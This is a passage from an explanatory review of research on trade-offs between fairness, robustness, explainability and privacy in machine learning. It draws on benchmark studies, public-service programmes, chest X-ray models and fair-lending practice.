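Most of the experiments described so far tested a few models on a few datasets, so they can show that a conflict occurs but not how common it is. Larger comparisons score many models on several goals. If fair models also tend to be robust, a bank choosing a model may find one that is both. But making its existing model fairer could still make it less robust, because the models compared differ in many ways besides fairness.

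### Four kinds of model on eight datasets

In *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness*, Singh, Varshney and colleagues (2021) trained four kinds of model on datasets ranging from 297 heart patients to more than 900,000 mortgage applications. They measured resistance to attack by the smallest change that reversed a prediction. To measure how faithful LIME's explanations were, they checked whether the features LIME ranked as important were the ones that most affected the model's confidence.

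| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness of explanations | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (many small trees) | Best on 7 of 8 datasets | Often in the bottom two | Among the best |
| Random forest | Good on most datasets | Usually second best | Among the best |
| Logistic regression | Relatively poor | Usually best | Relatively poor |
| Small neural network | Usually poor | Usually worst | Often worst |

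No model was best at everything. More accurate models tended to be more resistant to attack, but the most accurate model had some of the least faithful explanations. Logistic regression had an advantage on faithfulness because LIME's explanations are also linear models.

Fairness did not depend consistently on the type of model. In the mortgage data, lenders had approved Black applicants 91% as often as white applicants. Gradient boosting approved them 95% as often, but logistic regression only 25% as often. In bank marketing data, two of the models favoured older customers and the other two favoured younger ones.

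Singh and colleagues then retrained each model after reweighing, which changes the weight of each combination of group and outcome in the training data. This substantially reduced the gap in positive predictions between groups every time. Accuracy fell slightly for the tree-based models and often more for the neural network. Explanations changed little, except that the neural network's often became less faithful. Resistance to attack tended to fall, sometimes markedly, but rose in a few cases. The overall decline agrees with Tran and colleagues' finding that fairness penalties make networks easier to attack. However, each robustness score came from only 20 records per run.

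Changing the population did more damage, and both fairness and resistance to attack fell a lot when Singh and colleagues tested the models on people from other regions or backgrounds. One reason may be that the groups differed. In the income data, among people born in the United States, white people were twice as likely as others to have high incomes, but among people born elsewhere, they were less likely to.

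### Conflicts between fairness and robustness

Two scores can move in opposite directions without either affecting the other. Wider neural networks, for example, might be more accurate but easier to attack. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, try to separate such correlations from real trade-offs. They vary the strength of each of 12 bias-reduction methods from 0 to 1, for instance by applying the method to only part of the training data. They train networks at many settings and use an algorithm to infer from the results which quantities affect which others.

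The resulting graph has 46 nodes, including the methods, the width of the network and its scores. Ji and colleagues use it to estimate the average effect of switching a method on. If the method improves one score and worsens another, they count this as a trade-off and search the graph for quantities that affect both scores and could explain it.

They print the robustness results for one dataset, 1,000 German borrowers, with either sex or age as the protected attribute. Their counts add up to 88 conflicts between six measures of fairness and four of robustness. That is 15% of the possible combinations of method and measures, or 20% if they could not test robustness for the three methods that alter a model's outputs after training. Only 46 of the conflicts involve altered inputs. The other 42 involve attempts to work out whether a person's record was in the training data, which is usually considered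 a privacy problem.

The counts that Ji and colleagues report do not support their conclusion that trade-offs between fairness and robustness are "inevitable". They reason that bias-reduction methods usually affect a model's performance, but no pair of measures conflicted under more than five of the methods. For one measure of fairness and one attack, four methods caused a conflict when the protected attribute was sex, and none did when it was age. If only some methods cause a conflict, choosing another method avoids the conflict, at least in that dataset.

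The counts also reflect only the direction of each effect, not its size, so a tiny loss of robustness counts as much as a large one. A method that worsens both scores does not count as causing a trade-off, so the absence of a trade-off is not always a good result.

The explanations for the conflicts are less certain than the counts. Ji and colleagues inferred six graphs, one for each combination of dataset and protected attribute, averaging 138 links. Only 14 links appeared in all six. Six doctoral students who checked parts of the graphs disagreed with between 2% and 10% of the links, but their agreement with the rest does not establish that those links are real.

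### How often reducing bias lowers accuracy

The largest of these comparisons is by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*. They applied 17 bias-reduction methods to seven models on eight tasks, which gave 938 combinations after they excluded a few that the software did not support. They repeated each one 50 times, with a new random split of the data each time.

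Performance fell significantly in 53% of cases, averaged over 11 measures, and accuracy fell in 66%. Fairness improved significantly in 46% of cases, though this result depended on which gap was measured.

| Gap between groups | Cases in which it narrowed significantly |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 59% |
| Equal opportunity | 52% |
| Equalized odds | 50% |
| Accuracy parity | 24% |

These figures show how often performance fell, not by how much. Chen, Zhang and colleagues call a change large if it is at least 0.8 times the standard deviation between runs, and by this standard performance fell by a large amount in 42% of cases. But if the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is 0.5 percentage points, a drop of only 0.4 points counts as large.

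A crude alternative to these methods is to replace a random share of a model's predictions with the more common answer. This narrows most fairness gaps but lowers accuracy. A method that loses more accuracy than the crude alternative for the same gain in fairness is not worth using. Reweighing beat the crude alternative, or improved both fairness and performance, in 77% of runs, while the least successful method did so in 13%.

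Both fairness and performance got worse in 25% of all runs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared individual runs with the original model's average, so even with a method that had no effect, both scores would get worse in about a quarter of runs if fairness and performance varied independently from run to run. The differences between methods are more informative. Both scores got worse in 12% of runs with reweighing and in 68% with the least successful method, far more than chance would explain. A developer who tried only that method might conclude that improving fairness always greatly reduces performance.

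### Simpler models and fairness

Fewer researchers have compared simple and complex models on fairness across datasets. In *SoK*, Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) describe experiments in which Jabbari and colleagues varied the number of features available to a classifier and measured the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity. On both artificial and real data, the effect depended on how strongly the protected attribute, the other features and the outcome were correlated. If the protected attribute was even moderately correlated with the outcome, including it made the model much less fair by these measures, so leaving it out would make the model both simpler and fairer.

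This does not contradict Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem about simple rules, because a learning method given another variable may not find the better rule that the theorem proves exists. The theorem also uses a different measure of equity. Ferry and colleagues caution that the experimental results depend on using the number of features to measure interpretability.

Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, found that their small trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models when both were held to the same limit on the gap between groups. Another version of the work, *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022), reports that the accuracy lost by using interpretable models is often small, and that different bias-reduction methods can give vastly different results. For public policy tasks, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko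 and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and found that the models usually considered interpretable were no easier to explain than others.

### Image networks

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) scored 326 trained image classifiers on nine qualities in *Beyond Accuracy*. They measured fairness as class balance, which is high when a network is about equally accurate and confident on every image category. This doesn't measure fairness between groups of people.

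Across the networks, most qualities improved together. More accurate networks tended to be harder to attack and to have better class balance. Hesse and colleagues conclude that there are few trade-offs and that a network can do well on many qualities at once.

They also compared matched sets of networks that differed mainly in one design choice. The table shows average scores, from 0 to 1, without and with each change. Resistance to attack is the share of a network's accuracy that remains under attack.

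| Change | Accuracy | Resistance to attack | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.82 → 0.74 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.80 → 0.78 |
| Longer training with an updated recipe | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.78 → 0.75 |
| Pretraining on unlabelled images, then fine-tuning | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.79 → 0.81 |
| Learning from images and text together | 0.81 → 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.10 | 0.79 → 0.90 |
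| B-cos layers, designed for interpretability | 0.77 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.77 → 0.75 |

Adversarial training made networks more robust but slightly reduced their class balance, as in the single-dataset experiments by Xu and colleagues. Pretraining on unlabelled images improved both qualities, while the layers designed for interpretability worsened both. The relationship between robustness and class balance therefore depends on what the developer changes. Several of these differences are small. With only 11 adversarially trained networks, the fall in class balance is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

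The matched comparisons also help explain why the goals look compatible across all 326 networks. Hesse and colleagues found that more training data improved most qualities, so networks trained on large datasets tend to score well on several at once. This pattern can hide the losses that adversarial training causes in an individual network.

### Language models

Many benchmarks now score language models on both fairness and robustness. *Can Large Language Models Make Everyone Happy?* (2026) points out that these benchmarks mostly report each score separately and reveal little about trade-offs. But if a benchmark publishes both scores for each model, readers can compare the two.

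Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, tested 11 language models with up to eight billion parameters and compressed versions of several. Their robustness score covers tricky or unusual inputs, and their fairness score covers disparagement, stereotypes and biased preferences. Across the 11 original models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models.

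| Language model | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.1% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.6% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights removed | 47.3% | 72.0% |

Within a model, the effect on fairness and robustness also depends on the change. Pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero, lowered robustness in all 18 cases but raised the fairness score in 12 of them. Quantization, which stores weights less precisely, moved the scores in opposite directions in five of 12 cases, raised both in three and lowered both in four. Distillation from the 7B model raised both of the 3B model's scores by one to three points. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the 7B model being a more reliable teacher, but it scored lower than the 3B model on both goals, so the extra training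 may have helped for some other reason.

The fairness score probably does not measure a stable property, because it falls by 42 points between two neighbouring sizes of Qwen while robustness hardly changes. In the last row of the table, removing half of Llama's weights doubled its fairness score but lowered its ethics score from 81% to 60%. The damaged model may score as fairer only because it stopped expressing clear preferences, just as a bank would treat groups equally if it made decisions at random.

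Refusals can also distort the comparison. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) scores language models on fairness and two kinds of robustness, and counts refusals as errors in most of its measures. A model that refuses more often can therefore lose points on several goals at once, which makes the goals look more closely linked than they are, so the benchmark also records how often each model refuses.

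Reasoning before answering does not reliably help. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a test in which models built to reason explicitly were slightly safer than ordinary models prompted to reason step by step, but more vulnerable to bias.

### Why the results vary

The choice of fairness measure can create or remove a trade-off. When Ji and colleagues tried to reduce bias between men and women in the income data, eight of the 12 methods caused a trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity when they measured parity as the difference between approval rates, but only one did when they used the ratio. Suppose a method cuts approvals from 20% to 10% in one group and from 10% to 4% in the other. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 6, but the ratio worsens from 0.5 to 0.4. If accuracy also falls, the method trades accuracy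 for fairness as measured by the difference, but worsens both if fairness is measured by the ratio.

Methods also tend to do well on the measure they were designed for. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested a method that adjusts uncertain predictions to achieve demographic parity. It worsened both accuracy and demographic parity in 1.3% of runs, but both accuracy and equalized odds in 22.6%.

Singh and colleagues, Ji and colleagues, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues all use the American income data and the German credit data, so their results are not independent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 90% of papers on fairness use three datasets or fewer. A shared dataset may also differ between studies. For example, the COMPAS data had 7,214 defendants in one of these comparisons and 6,167 in another.

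Small datasets make the measured gaps between groups unreliable. If a researcher sets aside 30% of the German data for testing, the test set contains only about 60 women with good credit, so one changed prediction moves the women's true positive rate by more than 1.5 points. When Singh and colleagues used these data to test on a changed population, they had just 37 people.

Tuning also affects the results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used default settings for their three traditional models, which shows what a developer would get with little effort, not the best achievable result. Ji and colleagues searched for good combinations of methods, each applied at partial strength. This reduced the demographic parity gap from between 7 and 17 percentage points to below 4 in all six tests. Accuracy fell by 1.4 and 2.1 points in the two tests on income data but rose by 0.7 to 3.1 points in the other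 four. The rises on the German data are uncertain because one point there represents three people, but the results suggest that much of the accuracy lost with a single method is avoidable.

Finally, a model's scores can change because of the random seed used in training or an error in scoring. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three language models for medicine, law and finance, using three random seeds for each setting. The choice of seed barely affected how well the models learned the new material, but had a much larger effect on how often they complied with harmful requests. A scoring error had an even larger effect. The program that detected refusals did not recognize curly apostrophes, so it missed replies such as "I can’t" and inflated one model's compliance rate several-fold. That model's safety seemed to have collapsed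 until the error was corrected.

Random variation can look like unfairness in the same way. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested 18 language models that grade call-centre conversations. It first measured how much each model's grades varied by chance, and counted a difference between groups as bias only if it exceeded that variation. Without this step, an inconsistent model would appear both less robust and less fair, even if it was equally inconsistent for every group.

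## Evidence from medicine, public services and lending

The benchmark comparisons mostly reuse a few public datasets and set no limit on how many people can receive a positive prediction. In practice, a county may have only 500 places on a support programme, and a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere has different patients from the ones in the training data. There is less evidence from settings like these, but it is a better guide to the trade-offs of making a deployed model fairer.

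### Public services with limited places

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examined four cases in which help could reach only a small share of those who needed it. Three were projects with government agencies, and the fourth was a hypothetical programme using public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools.

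| Programme | What the model predicted | Places | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach in Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail within a year | 500 people | White and non-white |
| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | Serious safety violation within a year | 500 properties | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| Support for pupils in El Salvador | Not returning to school next year | 10,000 pupils | Pupils much older than their classmates, and others |
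| Advice on DonorsChoose funding requests | Not fully funded within four months | 1,000 requests | High-poverty schools and others |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of listed cases that turn out to have the predicted problem, and fairness by equal opportunity among the people who will have the problem.

The researchers trained many models, chose one with high precision, and gave each group its own cut-off. They set the cut-offs by working down each group's ranking until the list included the same share of the people with the problem in every group and all the places were full. They used one period's records to set the cut-offs and a later period's to test them, as an agency would have to.

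Without this adjustment, every project had large disparities. In Johnson County, the true positive rate was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the period. In El Salvador, the disparity between pupils reached 250%. Separate cut-offs brought the ratio of true positive rates between white and Black people close to one. In all four projects, precision changed by no more than one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500. None of these changes was statistically significant, but with only five to ten test periods per project, a small loss could have gone undetected.

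Choosing the best model for each group separately did no better than the simpler approach. In Johnson County it was less reliable for Hispanic people, who made up about 11% of the population, probably because the model that looks best on a small group often does so by luck. When Rodolfa and colleagues resampled the data so that more than 20% of people were Hispanic, it did as well as the simpler approach.

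### Why the loss was small

Suppose each of two groups contains 500 people who will return to jail. The county's list has 300 people from Group 1 and 200 from Group 0, and 55% of the people listed from each group will return. The list therefore includes 33% of the people in Group 1 who will return and 22% of those in Group 0. To equalize these shares, the county has to replace the lowest-ranked people from Group 1 on the list with the next people in Group 0's ranking.

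| Chance of return, people who lose a place | Chance of return, people who gain one | Places moved | Returners reached | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 0 | 33% and 22% | 55.0% |
| 50% | 45% | 58 | 27% in both groups | 54.4% |
| 50% | 20% | 79 | 25% in both groups | 50.3% |

If the model estimates everyone's risk correctly, the last people admitted from each group have about the same chance of returning, so the first swaps barely reduce the number of people admitted who would return. The reduction becomes serious if the county has to go far down Group 0's ranking, or if the chance of return falls steeply along that ranking because the model predicts poorly for that group.

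Rodolfa and colleagues similarly hypothesize that when the list is short, many people just below the cut-off also have the problem, so small adjustments are enough. The models may also have predicted about equally well for each group. They expect fairness adjustments to reduce precision more when the list is longer, but in Johnson County precision was nearly the same with and without the adjustment at every list length they tried.

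The choice of fairness definition may also have helped, since demographic parity reduced a lender's profit much more than equal opportunity did in Hardt and colleagues' credit data. The agencies could also use group membership to set the cut-offs, which is often illegal in lending.

These results are consistent with the proofs. Than's lower bound applies to equal error rates, which these programmes did not require. Pinzón and colleagues proved that equal opportunity can eliminate the benefit of prediction in some populations, but their theorem sets no minimum loss for other populations. The best fair list still can't be more precise than the best list of any kind, but in these four cases the difference was too small to matter. The conflict between fairness definitions also remains. In the second row of the table, 56% of the people listed from Group 1 will return, compared with 53% from Group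 0, although the two figures were equal before the adjustment.

### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Rodolfa and colleagues tested their cut-offs on later records from the same place, which is an easier test than moving a model to another hospital. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 neural networks on chest X-rays from Boston to detect fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, or the absence of any abnormality. They measured fairness by the gap in how often a network missed disease between groups defined by age, race, sex, or race and sex combined.

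With ordinary training, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults was as large as 30 percentage points. Existing methods could close gaps in the Boston data with little loss of AUROC, the chance that a network gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it. These methods included giving more weight to badly served groups and training the network to discard information about a patient's group. However, other measures got worse. Among networks trained to identify normal X-rays, those with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have larger gaps in calibration, as expected from the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues.

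Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Networks with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness carried over much less reliably. For fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the fairness gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was 0.98. For a collapsed lung, with patients grouped by both race and sex, it was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be the least fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of condition and patient grouping, five had a negative correlation and three had only a weak positive one.

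A gap can open because the move harms one group more than another:

new gap = old gap + (change in Group 1's error − change in Group 0's error)

One network was trained in California to recognize normal X-rays. The rate at which it declared ill patients healthy differed by 0.1 percentage points between women and men there. In Boston, that rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men than in California, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Making the network fairer in California could not have prevented this, because it was already fair there.

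A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing the new hospital's data. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing across 42 combinations of outside dataset, condition and patient grouping, and excluded networks with a much lower AUROC than the best. On average, choosing the network whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the network with the smallest gap in Boston. They measured how much the features revealed by training a second, simple classifier to guess the group from them. They give a p-value just below 10⁻⁹³ for the difference in gaps, but the calculation seems to treat 1,000 resampled averages as separate observations. With 42 overlapping settings, the real uncertainty must be far greater.

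### Should a network know a patient's group?

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing all information about groups from a network can create new bias. If the network's features have the same distribution in both groups, any decision that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity. The error rates of the two groups must then add up to at least the difference in disease prevalence between them. If 30% of one group and 10% of the other are ill, the two error rates total at least 20 percentage points.

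The alternative is to remove group information only among people with the same outcome, so that the network represents ill women like ill men and healthy women like healthy men. This produces equalized odds and allows the disease to be more common in one group. Parikh and colleagues tested both approaches after deleting half the positive cases from one group, which widened the difference between the groups. The table shows the gap in equalized odds, in percentage points.

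| Data | Ordinary training | All group information removed | Removed within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 28 | 40 | 8 |
| Dutch census | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| Crime in American communities | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| Taiwanese credit | 8 | 14 | 1 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Trying to remove all group information widened the gap in four of the five datasets without images and lowered AUROC by 0.07 to 0.19 across the five. On the X-rays, it roughly halved the gap and lowered AUROC by only 0.01. For medical images, the results therefore agree with those of Yang and colleagues more than the paper's argument suggests. One reason may be that the removal was incomplete, since a classifier could still guess a patient's sex from the X-ray features somewhat better than chance. Parikh and colleagues suspect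 that earlier successes had the same cause. Ordinary networks hold more information about groups than diagnosis requires, and removing the excess helps.

Removing group information within each outcome also works better when a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in the people who have it, because equalized odds still hold. In a test where the difference in prevalence grew, the gap in equalized odds stayed between 3 and 5 points. When all group information was removed, the gap in demographic parity grew from 2 to 19 points. The guarantee for equalized odds doesn't cover the moves to new hospitals that Yang and colleagues studied, because a new hospital also has different scanners and patients.

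Other recent work gives little reason to expect fairness to hold on data from new sources. *FairGen* (2026) describes a system that generates artificial medical images for training. In tests on three external image datasets, accuracy held up, but the fairness results varied with the measure used. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a large general-purpose model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients across five public X-ray datasets, and that its gaps were consistently larger than those of radiologists.

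### Lenders' searches for fairer models

An American lender can't copy the method from Johnson County, because setting a different cut-off for each race would be illegal disparate treatment. Lenders can instead look for a less discriminatory model, one that predicts about as well without using race but produces smaller disparities. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that such a model exists in nearly all cases, because many models can be almost equally accurate. *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), written from practical experience, reports success only in "many (but not all) cases".

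Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how lenders search for fairer models. Most of those who described a method said their firm removed one variable at a time and retrained the model. A few firms trained thousands of candidates and picked the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the original. Others accepted no loss of performance, and one participant recalled modellers who considered a difference of 0.000001 in AUROC meaningful. Another objected that a lender might let a model deteriorate by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it, yet refuse the same loss to make it fairer.

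Removing one variable at a time explores very few models. In the mortgage data that Singh and colleagues used, the racial disparity in approvals was far wider with logistic regression than with gradient boosting, and a search within one type of model would miss this difference. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across types for this reason, using mortgages as its example. It also describes an earlier method that either finds the least discriminatory linear model within a lender's business constraints or establishes that no linear model meets those constraints, in which case a nonlinear model still might.

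Lenders' caution about the law also limits the search. Outside mortgage lending, they rarely know applicants' race and usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. Random errors in these estimates make gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Many firms don't let the people who build a model see the results of its discrimination tests. One engineer described colleagues being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it.

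A large search can also mislead the lender. Suppose 1,000 models all have a true gap of 10 points, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model that looks best will appear to have a gap of about 6.8 points. In practice, the false improvement is smaller because the lender tests every model on the same applicants, which makes their errors similar. The lender still needs fresh records to confirm any improvement. Black and colleagues give no figures for how much the searches reduced disparities.

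Lenders must also tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the decision. They may use a complex model, but they have to know which variables lowered a particular applicant's score, and a low-fidelity post hoc explanation could identify the wrong ones. Firms also check whether each variable has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness, and some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables. A lender might therefore reject a fairer model because it relies on a variable that would make no sense as a reason for refusal. When readable models predict just as well, as in the FICO contest, lenders can explain their decisions with little loss of accuracy.

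The legal pressure to search has weakened. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended its lending regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, to state that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact (unjustified disparities from a rule that looks neutral). *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims. But according to Black and colleagues, courts have consistently read the Act as covering disparate impact. Two lawsuits are challenging the new rule, one of them described in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

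### Missing outcomes and missing studies

A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't calculate its true positive rate. Suppose it approves 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 45 of them repay. If five of the refused applicants would have repaid, the bank approved 90% of the group's repayers. If 30 would have, it approved only 60%. A measured gap in equal opportunity therefore depends on assumptions about how many refused applicants would have repaid. San Jose is in a better position because it eventually inspects every building on its list.

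Past decisions also affect the outcomes that are recorded. Whether someone returns to jail depends partly on whom the police choose to arrest, so a list that is fair by that measure may not be fair to people who need mental health care. One lender in the interviews compared its model's predictions with each group's historical default rates and considered the model low-risk if it did not widen the differences between groups. Like any test on biased outcomes, this check relies on the historical record being correct. The Johnson County figures also do not show whether the outreach helped each group equally, because Rodolfa and colleagues tested the adjusted lists on historical records.

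Published results may not be typical either. Rodolfa and colleagues drew three of their four cases from their own projects, and confidentiality agreements keep those data private. Regulators' examinations of lenders are also confidential, and one lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing for discrimination when no law requires it could increase a firm's legal risk. Medical studies often don't test models at other sites or compare results across patient groups. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Of these, 27 tested a model on data from an outside centre, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. Only 11 compared results across groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None had tested a remedy prospectively.

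## What reviews of the research and surveys of people report

Reviews of the research can make conflicts between fairness, robustness and explainability look more or less common, depending on how the reviewers chose their studies and whether they looked for benefits as well as harms.

### Reviews that look for harm

Cresswell found an example of a harmful interaction for every pair of five goals, and argues that finding these examples so easily strongly suggests that such interactions are common. However, Cresswell looked only for harm and mostly used one standard technique to represent each goal.

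The examples show that every pair of goals can conflict, but not how often. If researchers had run 200 experiments on each of the ten pairs and only 2% had found any harm, a reviewer could still expect to find about four examples per pair.

The examples also vary in strength. One supposed conflict between explainability and uncertainty is that LIME's explanations depend on the randomly altered copies of the input that it generates. That is a weakness of the explanation and doesn't make the model's own uncertainty estimates worse.

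A conflict between fairness and uncertainty is more convincing. Suppose a system gives doctors a list of possible diagnoses, which is longer when its predictions are less certain. The list may include the right diagnosis less often for some groups of patients. Lengthening those groups' lists can make the rates equal. But people make more accurate decisions with short lists, so doctors may make worse decisions about the patients the change was meant to help.

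### Reviews that also record benefits

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (*Implementing Responsible AI*, 2023) compiled ten interactions among six goals and described them as harmful, beneficial or dependent on circumstances. They chose goals whose interactions other researchers had already studied. Their list has no separate entry for the interaction between explainability and fairness or between explainability and robustness.

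The relationship between robustness and accuracy depends on the amount of training data. With few records, training a model to resist attacks can raise its accuracy, because it makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns. With plenty of records, the same training is likely to lower accuracy. Being open about how a model works can expose unfairness and create pressure to correct it, but it can also harm fairness by helping people exploit the system.

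Making a model fairer can also make it more accurate, although Sanderson and colleagues write that measures to promote fairness never improve accuracy under any definition of fairness. Under their own definition of individual fairness, the fairest model is the one with the lowest error rates for the most people, which they equate with maximizing overall accuracy, so a fairer model is a more accurate one. Blum and Stangl proved that group fairness requirements can also improve accuracy for some kinds of biased records.

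*Taming the Triangle* (Ferry, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2025) surveys the interactions between fairness, interpretability and privacy. It covers work up to early 2024, with a few later papers, and isn't meant to be exhaustive. It discusses tensions between fairness and interpretability under nine headings and benefits under two, but this may be because researchers publish more about problems.

Some methods make a model fairer by transforming its input variables, which can make even a very short model hard to read. A debt figure, for example, might become a mixture of debt, income and age that has no everyday meaning.

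Counterfactual explanations show refused loan applicants what they would have to change to be approved. Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns at least 30,000. If refused applicants earn 28,000 on average in one group and 22,000 in another, the explanations are accurate for everyone, but the second group has to raise its income by four times as much on average. Researchers have proposed methods that make this effort more equal.

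A fairness requirement can stop a model from becoming needlessly complicated, which may make it easier to read. A conflict between accuracy and fairness can also speed up the search for a readable model, because an algorithm that builds lists of rules can skip every list whose opening rules already make the required combination of accuracy and fairness impossible.

Ferry and colleagues also describe a proof that a guarantee of fairness can be incompatible with strict privacy. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect the finished model. Under its strictest form, an algorithm that can produce a model from one dataset must have some chance of producing the same model from any other, because one can turn the first dataset into the second one record at a time. But any model that gives different people different answers will violate fairness on some dataset. An algorithm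 that meets this privacy standard and guarantees fairness on its training data can therefore only produce models that give everyone the same answer.

This proof assumes that the guarantee of fairness never fails. If the bank accepts a small chance of an unfair model, the contradiction disappears. Sanderson and colleagues cite work on models designed to achieve approximate fairness together with differential privacy.

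### Why the reviews give no average effect

In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) chose their studies more systematically. They ran 156 queries, collected about 100,000 results from four databases, and summarized 380 of the papers. However, they were looking for work on robustness in general. Each query combined a word for robustness, a term for AI and one of 26 other terms. Four of the 26 concerned explanation, but none was "fairness", so the search may have missed many papers on the conflict between fairness and robustness. They also excluded papers that required expertise in a particular field, such as health care, where evidence from real decisions would be especially useful.

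Cresswell, Ferry and colleagues, and Sanderson and colleagues describe findings one at a time, rather than averaging the results of comparable studies as medical reviewers often do. Averaging would be difficult because the experiments use different attacks, fairness measures and models. Many also reuse the same few datasets, so an average would seem more precise than it is. A bank can use these reviews to learn which conflicts to check for, but not to estimate how much accuracy or robustness it would lose.

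### A proposed common cause

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, argue that these conflicts have a common cause. They describe each goal as requiring a model's behaviour to stay the same when something else changes.

| Goal | Change that should make no difference |
|---|---|
| Fairness | A different protected attribute, such as sex |
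| Robustness | A different environment, such as another hospital |
| Privacy | One person's record more or less in the training data |
| Explainability | An irrelevant change to the input (relevant changes should have a predictable effect) |

A model trained only for accuracy uses any information that improves its predictions. Two goals conflict when one requires the model to ignore information that the other requires it to use.

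Two goals can also require the same behavior from a model. Sanderson and colleagues cite text classifiers trained to give the same answer when certain words are swapped, such as "she" for "he". This training makes the classifiers more robust to such substitutions and can make them fairer.

The proposed remedy is to work out what causes what, so that developers can remove a misleading or unfair influence without removing useful information. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had already argued for this in *Causality Is Key to Understand and Balance Multiple Goals in Trustworthy ML*, taking one pair of goals at a time. One of their examples is the COMPAS score. If the police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they will arrest more of the residents who offend, and a model trained on arrests will overstate those residents' risk. Binkyte and colleagues argue that accounting for this could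 make predictions both fairer and more accurate. As in the simulations by Wick and colleagues, though, the gain in accuracy might appear only when predictions are compared with actual offences rather than recorded arrests.

### A simulated hospital

To illustrate the later version of their argument, Binkyte and colleagues simulated 6,000 patients and predicted who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. A simulated patient's age group affects readmission directly, through laboratory results, and through type of insurance. Binkyte and colleagues treat the laboratory results as legitimate medical information, and the direct effect and the effect through insurance as unfair.

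The hospital's policies also affect readmission, and its equipment leaves traces in the data. These traces have no effect on patients, but they reveal which hospital a patient was in. A model that relies on them may fail at a hospital with different equipment.

Binkyte and colleagues compared five methods. A standard fairness penalty brought the average predictions for the two age groups closer together. This suppressed both the legitimate and the unfair influences of age, so accuracy fell, and the model relied more on the equipment traces. Adding random noise to every variable to protect privacy also lowered accuracy, and an attacker could still use the laboratory results to help guess a patient's insurance.

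The causal model, which used only the laboratory results and the hospital, scored best on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability. A method that used less causal knowledge was the most robust at a hospital left out of training, but it had also trained on data from four extra simulated hospitals.

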